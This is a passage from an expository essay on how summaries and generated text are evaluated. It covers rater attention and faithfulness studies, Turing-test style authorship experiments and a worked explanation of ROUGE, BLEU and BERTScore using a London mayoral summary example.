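To test whether raters were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues included some mismatched responses, which came from the same model as the response beside them but answered a different prompt. The instructions told raters to judge facts regardless of the request, so they should have marked a correct recipe for sloe gin, shown under a request to summarise a news story, as irrelevant but not as factually wrong. Raters scored the mismatched response lower overall in over 97% of cases, but they also marked such responses as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often.

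Missed or forgiven errors can't explain this, because the mismatch added no factual errors to the text. A bad impression on one question seems to have affected raters' answers to the others, though some raters may just have misunderstood what "factually incorrect" was supposed to cover. A difference in polish might have a much smaller effect, because an awkward sentence is a far less blatant fault than answering the wrong question.

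Finding a tool easy to use doesn't always lead people to trust its output. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes a study by Bodanki and colleagues of a tool that summarises patients' notes in a group of seven hospitals. Of the clinicians surveyed, 97.8% found the tool easy to use, but only 45.9% were comfortable relying on its output with little verification. Their caution was justified, since an automated checker split 671 summaries into 40,452 small statements and flagged 11.79% of them as hallucinations. The exact rate is uncertain because the researchers had compared the checker with doctors' judgments on only five summaries, where the two agreed on 97% of statements.

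The clinicians were rating software rather than prose, and a tool can be easy to use because it takes one click. The published percentages also don't show whether the clinicians who trusted the summaries missed more errors than the others. Still, more than half of the clinicians were unwilling to accept a convenient tool's output without checking it, which we would not expect if the halo effect were strong.

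### Raters who judge only faithfulness

If forgiveness and general impressions were the main problem, asking raters a single narrow question and giving them the source should help. *STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) did this with 96 summaries of 32 short stories from Reddit, written by GPT and Claude models. The stories averaged under 800 words, so raters could read them in full. Four raters judged whether each summary was consistent with its story, and a summary passed if at least three said yes.

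Workers on Mechanical Turk passed 97% of the summaries, freelancers hired through Upwork passed 64%, and the researchers passed 45% when they did the same task themselves. Four people choosing at random would pass only 31% of summaries under this rule, so the Mechanical Turk workers must have answered "consistent" almost every time rather than clicking at random.

Subbiah and colleagues then hired three Upwork workers to go through every summary sentence by sentence and write a reason for each error they marked. Their agreement was excellent by the usual measure, kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

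κ = (*p<sub>o</sub>* − *p<sub>e</sub>*) / (1 − *p<sub>e</sub>*).

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is how often raters agree and *p<sub>e</sub>* is how often they would agree by chance. The workers' kappa was 0.85, which is high enough that researchers normally treat the labels as correct. The workers had found errors in 35 of the 96 summaries.

Three of the researchers also labelled the summaries, discussing each disagreement until they settled it. They found 19 unfaithful summaries that the Upwork workers had passed, and missed 11 that the workers had caught. In a third procedure, GPT-4 suggested possible errors and three new workers decided whether each was real. After merging the results and removing false alarms, the researchers counted 60 unfaithful summaries, and the share judged faithful fell from 63.5% to 37.5%.

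Careful workers with the source in front of them passed 25 of 60 unfaithful summaries, and their kappa was still high because they tended to miss the same errors. In one story, the narrator asks a woman to be his valentine and then says "Her heart was mine". The summary describes someone who dreams of finding love, but he kills her and cuts out her heart to eat it. Subbiah and colleagues remark that such errors are obvious once pointed out, which suggests that raters overlooked them rather than forgave them. When GPT-4 suggested possible errors, workers caught 50 of the 60 unfaithful summaries but also rejected about 15 of the 36 faithful ones.

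Stories full of double meanings are harder to check than news. Capable language models also wrote all the summaries, so we can't tell how many more of the same errors the raters would have caught in clumsier prose.

*Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) reports a related problem with ratings of ordinary news summaries. Most collections of rated summaries have one label per summary, and by the strict definition a single unsupported sentence should make that label "unfaithful". If each sentence gets a 1 when the source supports it and a 0 when it doesn't, the label should equal the lowest score. A summary with two supported sentences and one unsupported sentence should therefore get a 0, but a rater who goes by the average, 0.67, might call it faithful.

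Zhang, Feng and Zhou had five language models score the individual sentences in four collections, then compared the average and minimum sentence scores with the existing labels. In AggreFact-Other and HaluEval, the average correlated better with the labels than the minimum did for all five models. With the most accurate model, the correlations were 0.24 for the average and 0.19 for the minimum in AggreFact-Other, and 0.47 and 0.39 in HaluEval. In the other two collections, the average correlated better for only three of the five models.

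However, HaluEval is poor evidence about raters. It took its faithful summaries from existing references and used ChatGPT to write the unfaithful ones, so its labels reflect where each summary came from, not how a reader judged it. Without HaluEval, only one collection shows a consistent result. A manual check of sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries labelled faithful is more persuasive. It found that 61 of the 78 sentences across the four collections were unfaithful, including 22 of 28 in AggreFact-Other.

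The labels clearly contain mistakes, but "averaging" may be the wrong name for how they got there. Imagine a rater who applies the strict rule and notices each bad sentence with probability *q*. This rater will pass a summary with *k* bad sentences with probability

(1 − *q*)<sup>*k*</sup>,

assuming that each sentence is noticed or missed independently. If *q* is one half, a summary with one bad sentence passes half the time, and one with three passes an eighth of the time. The labels then follow the amount of error in a summary even though the rater has never knowingly forgiven any. The STORYSUMM results make this explanation at least as plausible as a lenient standard.

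### Doctors correcting drafts

Doctors who sign a medical record know more than crowdworkers and have more at stake. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a trial in a children's emergency department, where a language model drafted 58 discharge documents for doctors to correct. The doctors removed 18 of 22 unsupported additions but corrected only 6 of 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly.

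The same model wrote both, so the quality of its prose is unlikely to explain the difference. A doctor may wonder where an added claim came from, whereas a wrongly expanded abbreviation puts a plausible phrase where the doctor expects one. But it's unclear from the edits whether doctors missed the other 16 or noticed them and left them in. Doctors may have chosen not to correct them, since evaluators rated none of the discrepancies in the final physician-facing records as seriously consequential.

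*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (2025), a study at NYU Langone Health in New York, also used edits as its measure. Junior doctors spent ten minutes with a patient's record, then had three minutes to improve two summaries of the hospital stay, one by a physician and one by a language model. They changed less of the model's summaries, although senior doctors found more inaccuracies in those. *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, in Becker's Hospital Review, relates this to the tendency to trust polished AI output and overlook its mistakes.

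The junior doctors didn't know which summaries came from the model, so they can't have been deferring to a machine. Polished writing could have misled them, but the model's summaries may simply have needed less rewriting, since they were at least as complete, concise and cohesive as the physicians'. A count of edits includes both corrections of fact and improvements to the prose.

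## Does passing for human make a text good?

The junior doctors in New York edited summaries without knowing which ones a model had written. In many other evaluations, readers are asked only to guess whether a person or a machine wrote a text, and researchers count it as a success when a machine's text is mistaken for a person's. Such a test measures human-likeness. It measures quality only if the features that make a text seem human also make it good.

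### How human-likeness became a yardstick

The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the best-known test of this kind, the imitation game or Turing test, in 1950. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes the original version. An interrogator exchanges messages with a woman and with a man who pretends to be her, and has to decide which is the woman. Turing then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often. The machine can answer questions incorrectly and still pass, as long as its errors don't reveal that it is a machine.

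Researchers who build text generators borrowed the idea because they have no formula for good writing, and they took human writing as the standard. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) call human-quality text the field's "holy grail" and say it serves as an upper bound on what systems can achieve. ROUGE turns the same idea into a formula by giving higher scores to text that more closely resembles what a person wrote.

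Some studies tell raters to judge quality partly by how human a text seems. *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues, 2025) compared human and machine continuations of encyclopedia and news passages, and had raters measure quality by how "human-like, fluent, and coherent" a text seemed. This definition leaves out truth, but the accompanying five-point scale reserves the top score for accurate content. A rater who spotted a false date in a natural-sounding continuation could have given it the top score under the definition or marked it down under the scale. The two raters, who were both co-authors, did not know which texts were human. Their agreement was low, with a kappa of only 0.32 on a version that allows for near misses. The mixed instructions may have contributed to this, though people often disagree about overall quality anyway.

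### Guessing the author

Clark and colleagues gave 780 crowdworkers five short passages each and asked whether a person or a machine had written them. The passages were stories, local news articles and recipes. Workers who saw text from GPT-2, a 2019 model, were right 57.9% of the time. Those who saw text from its successor, GPT-3, were right 49.9% of the time, no better than chance.

The news articles illustrate how little passing for human has to do with being true. GPT-3 had only the headline and first sentence of a recent local story, plus three unrelated articles as examples, so it must have invented most of the details that followed. Workers judging whether a person or a machine wrote each article were right 51% of the time. They had no source to check the details against and were not asked whether the stories were true.

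When Clark and colleagues sorted 150 of the workers' explanations, 47% of the reasons were about form, such as spelling or tone, and 25% were about content. The rest were beliefs about what machines can do. Workers also drew opposite conclusions from the same feature. For example, some took a grammatical mistake as a sign of a careless person, and others took it as a sign of a bad program.

The researchers then tried three kinds of brief training on 1,170 new workers. Accuracy rose to 52% with written advice, 55% with three practice passages and their answers, and 53% with practice on pairs of human and machine passages. The practice passages doubled the share of workers' reasons that concerned content, yet accuracy rose by only five points. Careful reading helps only a little in identifying the author, because some people write silly stories and some machine stories are sensible. The small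 gain therefore doesn't mean that the workers judged content badly.

Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, identified features that mislead people about whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Across six experiments, 4,600 participants read profiles of the kind people write for job applications, dating sites and Airbnb. In the three main experiments, they judged correctly 50% to 52% of the time, and neither payment for correct answers nor immediate feedback improved their accuracy.

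| Feature of the profile | What readers took it to indicate | What it indicated |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | Machine | Machine |
| Repetition | Machine | Machine |
| Grammatical problems | Machine | Person |
| Long words or rare word pairs | Machine | Person |
| First person, or mentions of family | Person | Neither |

A separate group of crowdworkers looked for faults in the profiles without guessing who wrote them. They marked 13.6% of the machine's profiles as nonsensical, against 9.6% of the human ones, and 12.7% as repetitive, against 7.1%. People could therefore see that the machine's profiles were somewhat worse in these respects. The difference didn't show when participants had to guess the author, because they mixed useful cues with misleading ones.

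Jakesch and colleagues then selected machine-written profiles with features that readers associate with people. Participants judged 65.7% of these to be written by humans, compared with 51.7% of the profiles that people had written. Mentioning a family can make a machine-written profile seem human, even though the model invented the family.

### Newer models

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) gave interrogators five minutes to exchange messages with a person and a program at the same time. Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games when it was told to play an introverted young person who uses slang, and in 36% without that persona. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, in 23%.

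The persona changed the model's manner without adding to its knowledge, so better answers are unlikely to explain why it passed for human 73% of the time rather than 36%. Interrogators mostly cited style and the flow of the conversation as reasons for their verdicts. Their verdicts tended to be more accurate when they cited a gap in someone's knowledge, such as not knowing "something that any AI should know". A model may therefore have to give worse answers to pass for human.

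Interrogators would pick a perfect imitation as the human half the time, so a rate of 73% also means that GPT-4.5's messages differed from human ones, in ways that people read as human. An interrogator who reversed every verdict would have found the real person in 73% of those games.

Most later experiments also find that readers perform near chance at telling human from machine-written text. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), participants scored news articles on whether a human or a machine had written them, and both kinds got nearly the same scores. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people choosing between real and generated online discussions picked the real one 61% of the time. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reviews such experiments. It reports that spine surgeons could not pick out machine-written personal statements and that university lecturers did only slightly better than chance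 with academic prose.

In *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026), machine learning specialists judged whether research abstracts were written by a human, by a machine, or by a human with machine editing. Their expertise in the subject didn't help. They were right in 35 of 98 cases, where guessing would give about 33, and recognised only 3 of the 33 fully machine-written abstracts. One specialist attributed a machine-written abstract to "a well educated researcher".

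Familiarity with AI writing seems to help people recognise it. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired frequent users to read 300 articles, some by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro. The majority verdict of five of these readers was wrong about only one article, even though the researchers had tried to disguise some of the machine-written ones. Two raters in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) also did well at spotting machine-written survey answers, and the paper attributes this to respondents making little effort to hide them. Several of the 2026 experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, so they don't establish how well people can identify text from the latest models.

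### The argument from human-likeness to quality

Anyone who treats these results as evidence of quality is relying on an argument like this:

1. People write well.
2. Readers cannot tell this text from text that people wrote.
3. Therefore, this text is good.

The quality of human writing varies with the writer. The human stories Clark and colleagues used came from Reddit comments and were not selected for quality. In the profiles Jakesch and colleagues studied, crowdworkers found grammatical problems in 19.6% of the human-written texts and 14.8% of the machine-generated ones. Professional writing is not a reliable standard either, since human-written summaries can also contain claims missing from the source.

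"Cannot tell" always means by the cues that a particular reader uses. Suppose that half the texts are human, and let *P*(*c*) and *Q*(*c*) be the probabilities that a human and a machine-written text show the combination of cues *c*. The best accuracy anyone could reach with those cues is

½ + ½*d*, where *d* = ½ Σ<sub>*c*</sub> |*P*(*c*) − *Q*(*c*)|.

If spelling and tone have the same distribution in both kinds of text, *d* is zero and even an ideal reader who judges only by them does no better than chance. The texts could still differ completely in how often their names and dates are right. Accuracy near chance doesn't prove that *d* is zero, because readers may use their cues badly. A simple rule based only on the reports of nonsense and repetition would have correctly classified 58.8% of the profiles as human-written or machine-generated, so *d* was at least about 0.18. For the experienced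 readers in Russell and colleagues' experiment, *d* must have been close to 1.

Even if people write well and readers can't tell machine-written text from theirs, it follows that the machine-written text is good only if readers would notice a worse one. *Interrupting the Chain* (2026) measured judgments of truth and of authorship separately. Participants recognised 75.1% of false machine-written texts as false, but only 58.6% as machine-written. They recognised 65.8% of the truthful ones as true and 44.6% as machine-written. Researchers who want to know whether a text is true should evidently ask about that directly.

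However, the same figures offer the argument some support. Participants mistook machine text for human writing more often when it was true than when it was false. Seeming human was therefore somewhat related to being true, but it was a much weaker guide than asking participants whether the text was true.

A test with results near chance is also no longer useful for ranking systems. In *Can Humans Tell?*, text from models with as few as 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, scored no differently from GPT-4o's, though the small models may still make more mistakes. Wellyanto and colleagues respond to the success of language models with a harder game, in which a program has to imitate a particular person in front of that person's friends. Friends picked the real person over the program in 13 of 20 rounds, too few rounds to rule out chance. A harder game may again distinguish good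 imitators from bad ones, but it still tests imitation rather than the quality of the text.

### Do readers want human-like text?

If seeming human made text better, readers should prefer text that sounds more human. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, tested this with a score for human-like tone. For a text *s*, it is

*T*(*s*) = log [*P*("he said" or "she said", then *s*) / *P*("it said", then *s*)],

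where GPT-2 supplies the probabilities. "Hello!" scores above zero and computer code below. The score measures whether a text sounds like an individual talking, which is narrower than whether readers would believe that a person wrote it.

In five collections of people's choices between answers, with over 400,000 examples in total, the preferred answers sounded less human on average. The differences were small, at most about 4%, and for greetings the preferred answers sounded more human. People may also have chosen answers for reasons other than how human they sounded. When a user asked a model its age, the rejected answer was "i am 30 years old" and the preferred one explained that it was an AI. The user may have wanted the truth. In several of the published examples, the rejected answer also comes from a weaker model.

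A more controlled comparison trained one model to sound less human and compared it with the original version on 500 prompts. People preferred the less human version for 40% of prompts and the original for 36%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The result is better evidence that a human tone brings no general advantage than that people dislike it.

Developers have trained their models away from human-likeness. A base model learns to continue text, and post-training then turns it into an assistant using examples and ratings of good answers. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) had the base and post-trained versions of several models continue the same human-written openings. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' continuations and 9.2% of the base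 models'.

Detectors may have learned mainly from assistants' writing, which would exaggerate the gap. Anand and colleagues therefore also measured how much each text overlapped with a large collection of writing from before 2023. If ℓ<sub>*i*</sub> is the length of the longest run of words starting at word *i* that also occurs in the collection, the score for a text of *N* words is

ρ = (1/*N*) Σ ℓ<sub>*i*</sub>.

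Human text scored highest and post-trained text lowest in all five genres. If human-likeness were the same as quality, this would mean that post-training makes models worse writers. It may make their style worse, but it would be odd to conclude that it makes them less useful. A recognisable style would also explain why people who use these models every day identify their writing so easily.

### When readers know who wrote it

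Preferences can also change when readers learn, or think they learn, who wrote a text. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which tells one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They had GPT-4 write the story in 30 of those styles, and 556 people chose which version suited the style better.

| Labels on the two versions | Share choosing GPT-4's version |
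|---|---|
| None | 55.3% |
| Correct | 47.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% |

The passages were the same throughout, so the 13.7-point gap between correct and swapped labels comes from the labels. Some of it may reflect Queneau's fame, because the human label named him. The researchers checked this with neutral labels, but only on language models, whose choices the original labels had shifted even more than people's.

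Labels don't always have this effect. Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, showed 254 people one of two very short stories by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Ratings averaged 4.72 out of 7 when the label named a human author and 4.52 when it named an AI. The 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly 0.2 in the AI's favour to 0.6 in the human's, so a modest penalty for the AI label is still possible. The label did affect how much effort readers thought the story had taken. They typically guessed 148 minutes of writing under the human label and 6 under the AI label.

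Among Akpinar and colleagues' specialists, ratings were higher with disclosure. On a scale from −2 to 2, trust rose from 0.38 to 0.78 for human-written abstracts and from 0.28 to 0.83 for human-written abstracts that a model had edited. For fully machine-written abstracts, it barely changed, from 0.51 to 0.54. Akpinar and colleagues say disclosure raised trust in all three types of abstract, but the last change is too small to support that.

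### When human-likeness is a fair goal

Some kinds of writing are supposed to sound human. A character in a novel should talk like a person, and a message written on someone's behalf should sound like them. Jones and Bergen treat the Turing test as a measure of whether a program can stand in for a person unnoticed, which is useful to anyone worried about fraud. A friendly greeting does no harm in conversation, but *Dehumanizing Machines* (Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes politeness from a system's claim to be human, which might not be desirable at all.

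Asking whether a text passes for human is a poor substitute for asking whether it is good, even in fiction, where the test is most defensible because nobody checks a short story against a source. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites an experiment in which readers correctly identified who wrote poems only 46.6% of the time and rated the machine's poems higher for rhythm and beauty. A poet or a developer can learn more about the poems' quality from those ratings than from the guesses about authorship.

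Readers of a news summary gain nothing from believing that a person wrote it. Clark and colleagues recommend testing whether a text is useful for its purpose, and give the example of an evaluation in which people rate how helpful models' advice is.

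## How is ROUGE computed, and which errors does it miss?

Asking people how useful a summary is takes time and money, so researchers usually compute an automatic score as well or instead. That score is usually ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation).

Lin (2004) proposed ROUGE as a stand-in for the judges at the Document Understanding Conference, an annual contest for summarisation programs. The judges scored how much of the right content each system's summaries covered, and Lin compared those coverage scores with the systems' average ROUGE scores. For 100-word summaries of single documents, one common version of ROUGE correlated with coverage at 0.84 on the 2001 data and 0.99 on the 2002 data. For summaries of several documents, the correlations were often much lower. These tests show that ROUGE can estimate coverage when averaged over many summaries, but not whether a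 particular summary with a high score is likely to be true.

### The formulas

An *n*-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs. For a summary *s* and a reference *r*, let *C<sub>s</sub>*(*g*) and *C<sub>r</sub>*(*g*) be the number of times the *n*-gram *g* occurs in each. The number of matches is

*M* = Σ<sub>*g*</sub> min(*C<sub>s</sub>*(*g*), *C<sub>r</sub>*(*g*)).

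Taking the smaller count is called clipping. Without it, a summary that repeated "London" ten times would get ten matches from a reference that contains the word once.

If the summary has *N<sub>s</sub>* *n*-grams in total and the reference has *N<sub>r</sub>*, then

recall = *M* / *N<sub>r</sub>* and precision = *M* / *N<sub>s</sub>*.

Recall is the share of the reference that turns up in the summary, and precision is the share of the summary that comes from the reference. Recall alone works well enough when every summary has the same length limit, as in the contests. Without a limit, a system could raise its recall just by writing more. Most researchers therefore report F1, which combines the two:

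F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2*M* / (*N<sub>s</sub>* + *N<sub>r</sub>*).

ROUGE-L uses the same formulas with single words, but *M* is the length of the longest common subsequence. This is the longest list of words that occur in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Lin's package also included versions that favour unbroken matches or count pairs of words that may have gaps between them.

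Two further choices affect the score. Many programs first apply stemming, which strips word endings so that "elected" and "election" both become "elect". If there are several references, a program can score the summary against each and keep the highest score or the average, as *References Matter* (Casola, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes.

### The mayoral summaries, scored by hand

The reference for the London mayoral article is the BBC's opening sentence, "Zac Goldsmith will contest the 2016 London mayoral election for the Conservatives ...", which has 16 words and 15 word pairs. BERTS2S's faithful summary, "Zac Goldsmith has been chosen to contest the London mayoral election", has 11 words and 10 pairs.

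- **ROUGE-1:** the two sentences share nine words (Zac, Goldsmith, has, been, contest, the, London, mayoral, election). Precision is 9/11, recall is 9/16, and F1 is 18/27, or 66.7 on the usual scale from 0 to 100.
- **ROUGE-2:** they share five pairs ("Zac Goldsmith", "has been", "contest the", "London mayoral", "mayoral election"), so F1 is 10/25, or 40.0.
- **ROUGE-L:** the longest common subsequence is "Zac Goldsmith contest the London mayoral election". "Has been" drops out because it comes before "contest" in one sentence and after it in the other. Seven words give an F1 of 14/27, or 51.9.

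Maynez and colleagues report the same three numbers. Of their five systems' sentences for this article, this one scores highest on all three measures and is also the only faithful one.

It is easy to construct sentences for which it doesn't. The table compares BERTS2S's sentence with altered copies of the reference and two paraphrases.

| Sentence | True? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
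| BERTS2S's summary | Yes | 66.7 | 40.0 | 51.9 |
| Reference with "Sadiq Khan" for "Zac Goldsmith" | No | 87.5 | 86.7 | 87.5 |
| Reference with "2020" for "2016" | No | 93.8 | 86.7 | 93.8 |
| Reference with "will not contest" | No | 97.0 | 90.3 | 97.0 |
| Reference without "it has been announced" | Yes | 85.7 | 84.6 | 85.7 |
| "Voters in an online primary picked the Richmond Park MP to run" | Yes | 7.1 | 0 | 7.1 |
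| "Tories have picked the Richmond Park MP as their contender to succeed Boris Johnson" | Yes | 6.7 | 0 | 6.7 |

The sentence that calls Khan the Conservative candidate scores more than 20 points higher on ROUGE-1 than the true summary. It even scores higher than a copy of the reference that omits only "it has been announced", a phrase most editors would cut.

The paraphrase about the online primary shares only the word "the" with the reference. It doesn't say which election the MP is running in, which might justify a low score. But the last sentence in the table also conveys the party and the office, and it scores slightly lower because it is longer and "the" is again the only match. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) gives another example of a factually correct text that loses points for using synonyms.

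The scores in the high eighties and nineties are artificial, because a real system is unlikely to produce a near-copy of a reference it has never seen. The drop in score from each error is still realistic, since ROUGE is computed the same way for any summary.

### Why a false name costs so little

In the formula for *M*, every word counts once. "Goldsmith" is worth as much as "it". If a summary matches an *n*-word reference except for *k* substituted words, and none of the substitutes occurs in the reference, its ROUGE-1 score is

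1 − *k*/*n*.

A wrong surname, year or vote count is usually only one or two words, however much it changes the meaning. The longer the text, the less such an error lowers the score. One wrong number takes 6.3 points off a 16-word sentence but only 1.7 points off a 60-word summary. Adding "not" to the 16-word sentence takes off only 3.0 points, for an F1 of 32/33, because it removes no matching word and only makes the sentence one word longer.

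ROUGE-2 is a little stricter than ROUGE-1, since a wrong word in the middle of a sentence breaks two word pairs, but a harmless synonym in the same place lowers the score just as much.

Leaving out common words such as "the" and "has", which researchers call stop words, does not always help. In Lin's tests on 100-word summaries of several documents from 2001, removing them raised the correlation between ROUGE-1 and coverage from 0.56 to 0.86, but for ten-word summaries from 2003 it lowered the correlation from 0.95 to 0.90. Nor does it fix the mayoral example. Without "will", "the", "for", "it", "has", "been" and "to", the reference has nine words left. The false sentence about Khan matches seven of them and scores 77.8, still higher than the 75.0 for BERTS2S's true sentence.

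Weighting names and numbers more heavily would help with the Khan example, but the score still wouldn't take the source article into account. Anything in the summary that isn't in the reference lowers precision, whether or not the article supports it.

ROUGE penalizes extra words that don't match the reference, whether or not the article supports them. A summary generated by TCONVS2S began "Former London mayoral candidate Zac Goldsmith has been chosen to stand" and scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1. The article doesn't support the first four words, and without them the summary would score 57.1. Replacing them with "Eton-educated Tory MP", which the article does support, leaves the score at 50.0. ROUGE can also reward unsupported content. For example, a system earns credit for the year 2016, which is in the reference but not in the rest of the article.

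### BLEU and BERTScore

BLEU and BERTScore, two other reference-based metrics, often appear next to ROUGE. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, is based on precision. It usually takes the geometric mean of the precisions for runs of one to four words, then applies a penalty if the output is shorter than the reference. The false sentence about Khan gets a BLEU score of 86.1. BERTS2S's true summary gets 0, because no run of four words matches and a geometric mean that includes a zero is zero. This rarely happens when researchers compute BLEU over a whole test set, as they normally do, but the example shows how much BLEU depends on exact phrasing. BERTScore measures how similar words are instead of requiring exact matches. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. BERTScore then pairs each word in one text with the most similar word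 in the other, and uses the average similarities in place of recall and precision. "Run" can now get partial credit for "contest", so true paraphrases should do much better. But the names of two politicians in the same race may also count as similar, and a wrong name would then lower the score even less than it does under ROUGE.

### Does ROUGE-L measure fluency?

Researchers, including Maynez and colleagues, often report ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 as measures of how informative a summary is and ROUGE-L as a measure of fluency. Using ROUGE-L this way is somewhat plausible because it depends on word order, and jumbled words are not fluent.

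The claim doesn't seem to come from Lin's presentation of ROUGE. Lin writes that ROUGE-N "estimates the fluency of summaries" when *n* is greater than 1, but makes no such claim for ROUGE-L. Lin's example for ROUGE-L shows a difference in content. Against the reference "police killed the gunman", "police kill the gunman" has a ROUGE-L recall of 3/4 and "the gunman kill police" has a recall of 2/4, while ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 give the two sentences equal scores. ROUGE-L does better here because it picks up the difference in who killed whom. Apart from the verb ending, the two sentences are equally good English.

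The mayoral summaries are also evidence against reading ROUGE as a measure of fluency. PTGEN's muddled sentence about Nigel Goldsmith has a ROUGE-L score of 28.6, while TRANS2S's grammatical sentence about Khan scores 23.5. The paraphrase about the online primary is good English but scores 7.1. The ungrammatical string "Zac Goldsmith contest 2016 London mayoral election Conservatives has been announced" scores 81.5 because all 11 of its words occur in the reference in that order.

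ROUGE-L might still track fluency across systems if some of them write gibberish, because gibberish will seldom match a well-written reference for long. ROUGE-1 could too, if the systems that write badly also choose the wrong content. Once every system writes grammatical sentences, differences in ROUGE-L must come mostly from something other than fluency.

### One writer's choices

Two competent people summarising the same document will choose different content and wording. Casola and colleagues measured these differences using three collections with several human-written summaries per document. They scored each human summary against the others, as if a system had produced it. The average ROUGE-L scores were 28.5, 27.5 and 24.9 out of 100, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a summary is bad.

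In the *SummEval* collection, the highest- and lowest-scoring human summaries of the same article differed by an average of about 35 points on ROUGE-1, while the best and worst systems differed by an average of less than 20. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because they use slightly different sets of references, but the choice of reference clearly has a large effect on the score.

The choice of reference can even change which system ranks first. Casola and colleagues repeatedly picked references at random, ranked the systems by their scores, and compared the rankings. With one reference per document, which is all that most datasets have, the rankings from ROUGE and BLEU agreed only weakly or moderately on two of the three collections. They agreed well on the third, where summaries were limited to 75 characters. On *SummEval*, ROUGE needed between five and ten references to give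 rankings as stable as BERTScore's with one, if each summary kept its highest score across the references. Averaging the scores instead gave more stable rankings.

ROUGE therefore measures overlap with one writer's choice of content and words. Low scores can reveal real errors. TRANS2S's sentence about Khan scores low on ROUGE-1 (35.3) partly because the news was about somebody else, and a summary that shares hardly any words with several good references has probably left out something important. But good paraphrasing can also lower the score, and a summary with a high score can still contain a false name or be missing a "not".

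### How widely researchers use ROUGE

ROUGE became nearly compulsory in summarisation research. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) reports that every paper that introduced a new summarisation model at the main computational linguistics conferences in 2021 used ROUGE, and that 69% used no other metric. Researchers had told the computer scientist Ehud Reiter that a new model with poor ROUGE scores was almost impossible to publish, whatever human evaluations showed. In *Why is ROUGE so popular?*, Reiter also describes a student whose summaries had good ROUGE scores but were full of hallucinations. The student had followed the papers in the field and found it hard to accept that anything was wrong.

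In a newer count, Casola and colleagues found ROUGE in 79% of recent summarisation papers and BERTScore in 44%. This is not necessarily a decline from 100%, because they counted all summarisation papers, not just those with new models. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 text-generation papers published between 2020 and 2025. The share that used language-model judges rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025. Even so, ROUGE and BERTScore remained the dominant automatic metrics for summaries, and researchers mostly added newer methods to the old ones instead of replacing them.

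Few papers explain what they use ROUGE or any other metric to measure. Yang and colleagues checked a sample of 50 papers by hand and found that only 21% to 36% of the mentions of a metric named the quality it was meant to measure (the two people checking did not always agree). *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (2024), a survey of 110 papers from 2023, found no reason given for 77% of the metrics used. Researchers also seem to choose versions of ROUGE mainly out of custom. According to *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, they had no empirical grounds for settling on ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L, and the contests ROUGE was made for switched to other versions from 2005.

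A better argument for ROUGE is that it is cheap, works in many languages and always gives the same result for the same texts and settings. But papers often leave out the settings. In the survey of papers from 2023, 62.6% of those that used ROUGE gave no details of the implementation. Grusky (2023) reviewed more than two thousand papers and found that most ROUGE scores could not be reproduced because details like these were missing, and that many papers had used software that calculated the scores incorrectly.

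Differences between ROUGE packages can be as large as the improvements that papers report. *CiteBench* (2022), a test of programs that write about scientific citations, reports that switching from one package to another raised its ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores by about three points, mainly because the second package applied stemming by default.

In the mayoral example, stemming reverses the ranking of two systems. Without it, PTGEN's "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith has been elected as the new mayor of London…" scores 28.6 on ROUGE-1, and TRANS2S's sentence about Khan scores 29.4. Stemming raises PTGEN's score to 45.7 and TRANS2S's to 35.3. PTGEN's score rises because "elected" now matches "election", "mayor" matches "mayoral" and "Conservative" matches "Conservatives". The first two of these matches come from the false claim that Goldsmith has already been elected mayor.

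## Does a higher ROUGE score mean a more faithful summary?

A false summary that nearly copies the reference can outscore a true one on ROUGE, but real systems seldom write such summaries. Researchers test how well ROUGE tracks faithfulness in real output by having people check summaries against their sources and comparing those judgments with the scores. Maynez and colleagues did this on a large scale in 2020 and found that summaries with higher scores were faithful slightly more often. Other studies found a stronger correlation or none, and much of the difference seems to come from how heavily the systems copied from the source.

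### Five hundred BBC articles

Maynez and colleagues randomly selected 500 XSum articles that they had kept out of training. For each article, annotators checked the BBC's own summary sentence and summaries from four systems, for a total of 2,500 article-summary pairs. The researchers left out GPT-TUNED because of its poor ROUGE and BERTScore results, so the annotators did not check the faithfulness of the lowest-scoring system.

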